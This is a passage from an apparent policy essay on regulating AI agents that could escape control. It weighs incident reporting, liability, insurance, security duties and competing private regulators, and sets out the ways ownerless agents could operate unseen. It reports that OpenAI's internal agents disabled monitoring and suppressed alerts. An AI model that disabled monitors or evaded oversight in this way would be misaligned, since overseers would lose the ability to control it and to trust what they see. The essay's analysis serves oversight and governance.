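If an incident causes $10 million in damages and has a 25% chance of being discovered, the penalty for concealing it has to exceed $30 million, on top of the damages, to make reporting cheaper. Lower damages for prompt reports would also encourage disclosure. Similarly, American aviation regulators usually don't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a confidential NASA programme.

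Incident reports contain less information about the public than a register of every agent would, but they still need limits on use. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the Force, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which would keep the registry under Senator Warner's bill. If the government adopted both incident reporting and the registry, officials who all answer to the president would hold the reports, the registry and the surveillance data.

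### Security duties and competing regulators

If a company's models might escape, a law could require it to isolate its tests, protect the models' weights, monitor its agents and be able to stop them quickly. OpenAI says its stronger safeguards have needed "substantial engineering work" and meaningful amounts of compute, and have delayed research, according to Fortune (2026). A few developers would bear these burdens, not everyone who rents a server.

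Such duties can fail even when a company intends to obey them. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, as California notes in its complaint (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). So the monitor has to run where the agents can't reach it, and outsiders need to try to defeat it.

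Governments struggle to write detailed rules for this, because most of the knowledge is inside the companies. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets" as a solution:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which compete for customers.
3. Each AI developer has to choose one of them.
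4. The private regulator writes the technical requirements and checks that its customers meet them.
5. The government checks that the regulator's methods achieve the outcome, and can withdraw its licence if they don't.

Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that Hadfield says self-regulation now leaves largely to industry. A developer that one regulator treated unfairly could move to another, so no single office could shut it down by refusing a certificate. But developers might also move to whichever regulator required the least.

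The government's check has to prevent that, and rare accidents make checking difficult. Suppose a regulator supervises ten developers for five years and none loses control of an agent in a serious way. Even if each had a 3% chance of such a failure every year, the record would be clean this often:

$$(1-0.03)^{10 \times 5} \approx 22\%$$

A clean record therefore proves little. Officials would have to stage escapes and see whether each regulator's customers caught them.

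### How the measures fare against different agents

| Measure | Agent with a known developer | Stolen or open-weight model | Ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Works if the developer can pay | Reaches a developer that guarded its weights badly, but may discourage open publication | Reaches only whoever released it, if police find them |
| Incident reports | Warn other targets | Reveal a theft, but not what strangers do with the model | Depend on victims and hosts |
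| Insurance | Pays victims and rewards precautions | Could cover theft, but hardly every later user | Pays only through a common fund |
| Security duties | Prevent or shorten escapes | Make theft harder, but do nothing about published weights | Keep some from arising |
| Competing regulators | Check the developer's safeguards | Can check a model before its release | No customer to regulate |

Enforcement is easier when the developer is known, as in the 2026 incidents that investigators have traced. State attorneys general could use existing laws against OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint letter telling the company to preserve its records and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe.

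Making developers liable for harm done with stolen weights gives them a reason to guard the weights. Liability is harder to apply to models that developers publish openly. Suppose a million people download a model, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of using it to do $1 million of damage in a year. Strict liability would cost the developer an expected $10 million a year for a product it gives away, so it would probably stop publishing, and the law would in effect ban open-weight models without legislators having voted for a ban. Holding developers liable only if they failed to test for serious dangers before publishing would be less sweeping, but it would leave harm from a properly tested model uncompensated.

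Most of these measures work against ownerless agents only in advance, by making escapes, thefts and careless releases rarer. If such an agent is already running on a rented server, requiring hosts to act on credible reports would still reach it, without any register of agents or customers.

### What only broader controls would reach

Three kinds of ownerless agent would remain. One rents a server anonymously and has not yet done anything that anyone would report. Customer checks could stop it from renting the server, whereas a duty to act on reports applies only after somebody notices harm. The difference matters most if the first harm is very large.

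Another kind of rogue agent rents servers from a host in a country that ignores abuse reports. Reaching it would require an agreement that bound the host's government, because stricter domestic rules would not apply there. The third kind runs a small open-weight model on a home computer, so there is no hosting company to notify. An internet provider could cut off the connection once a victim had traced the attack. Finding the agent before then would require permits for gaming computers or monitoring of nearly everyone's activity.
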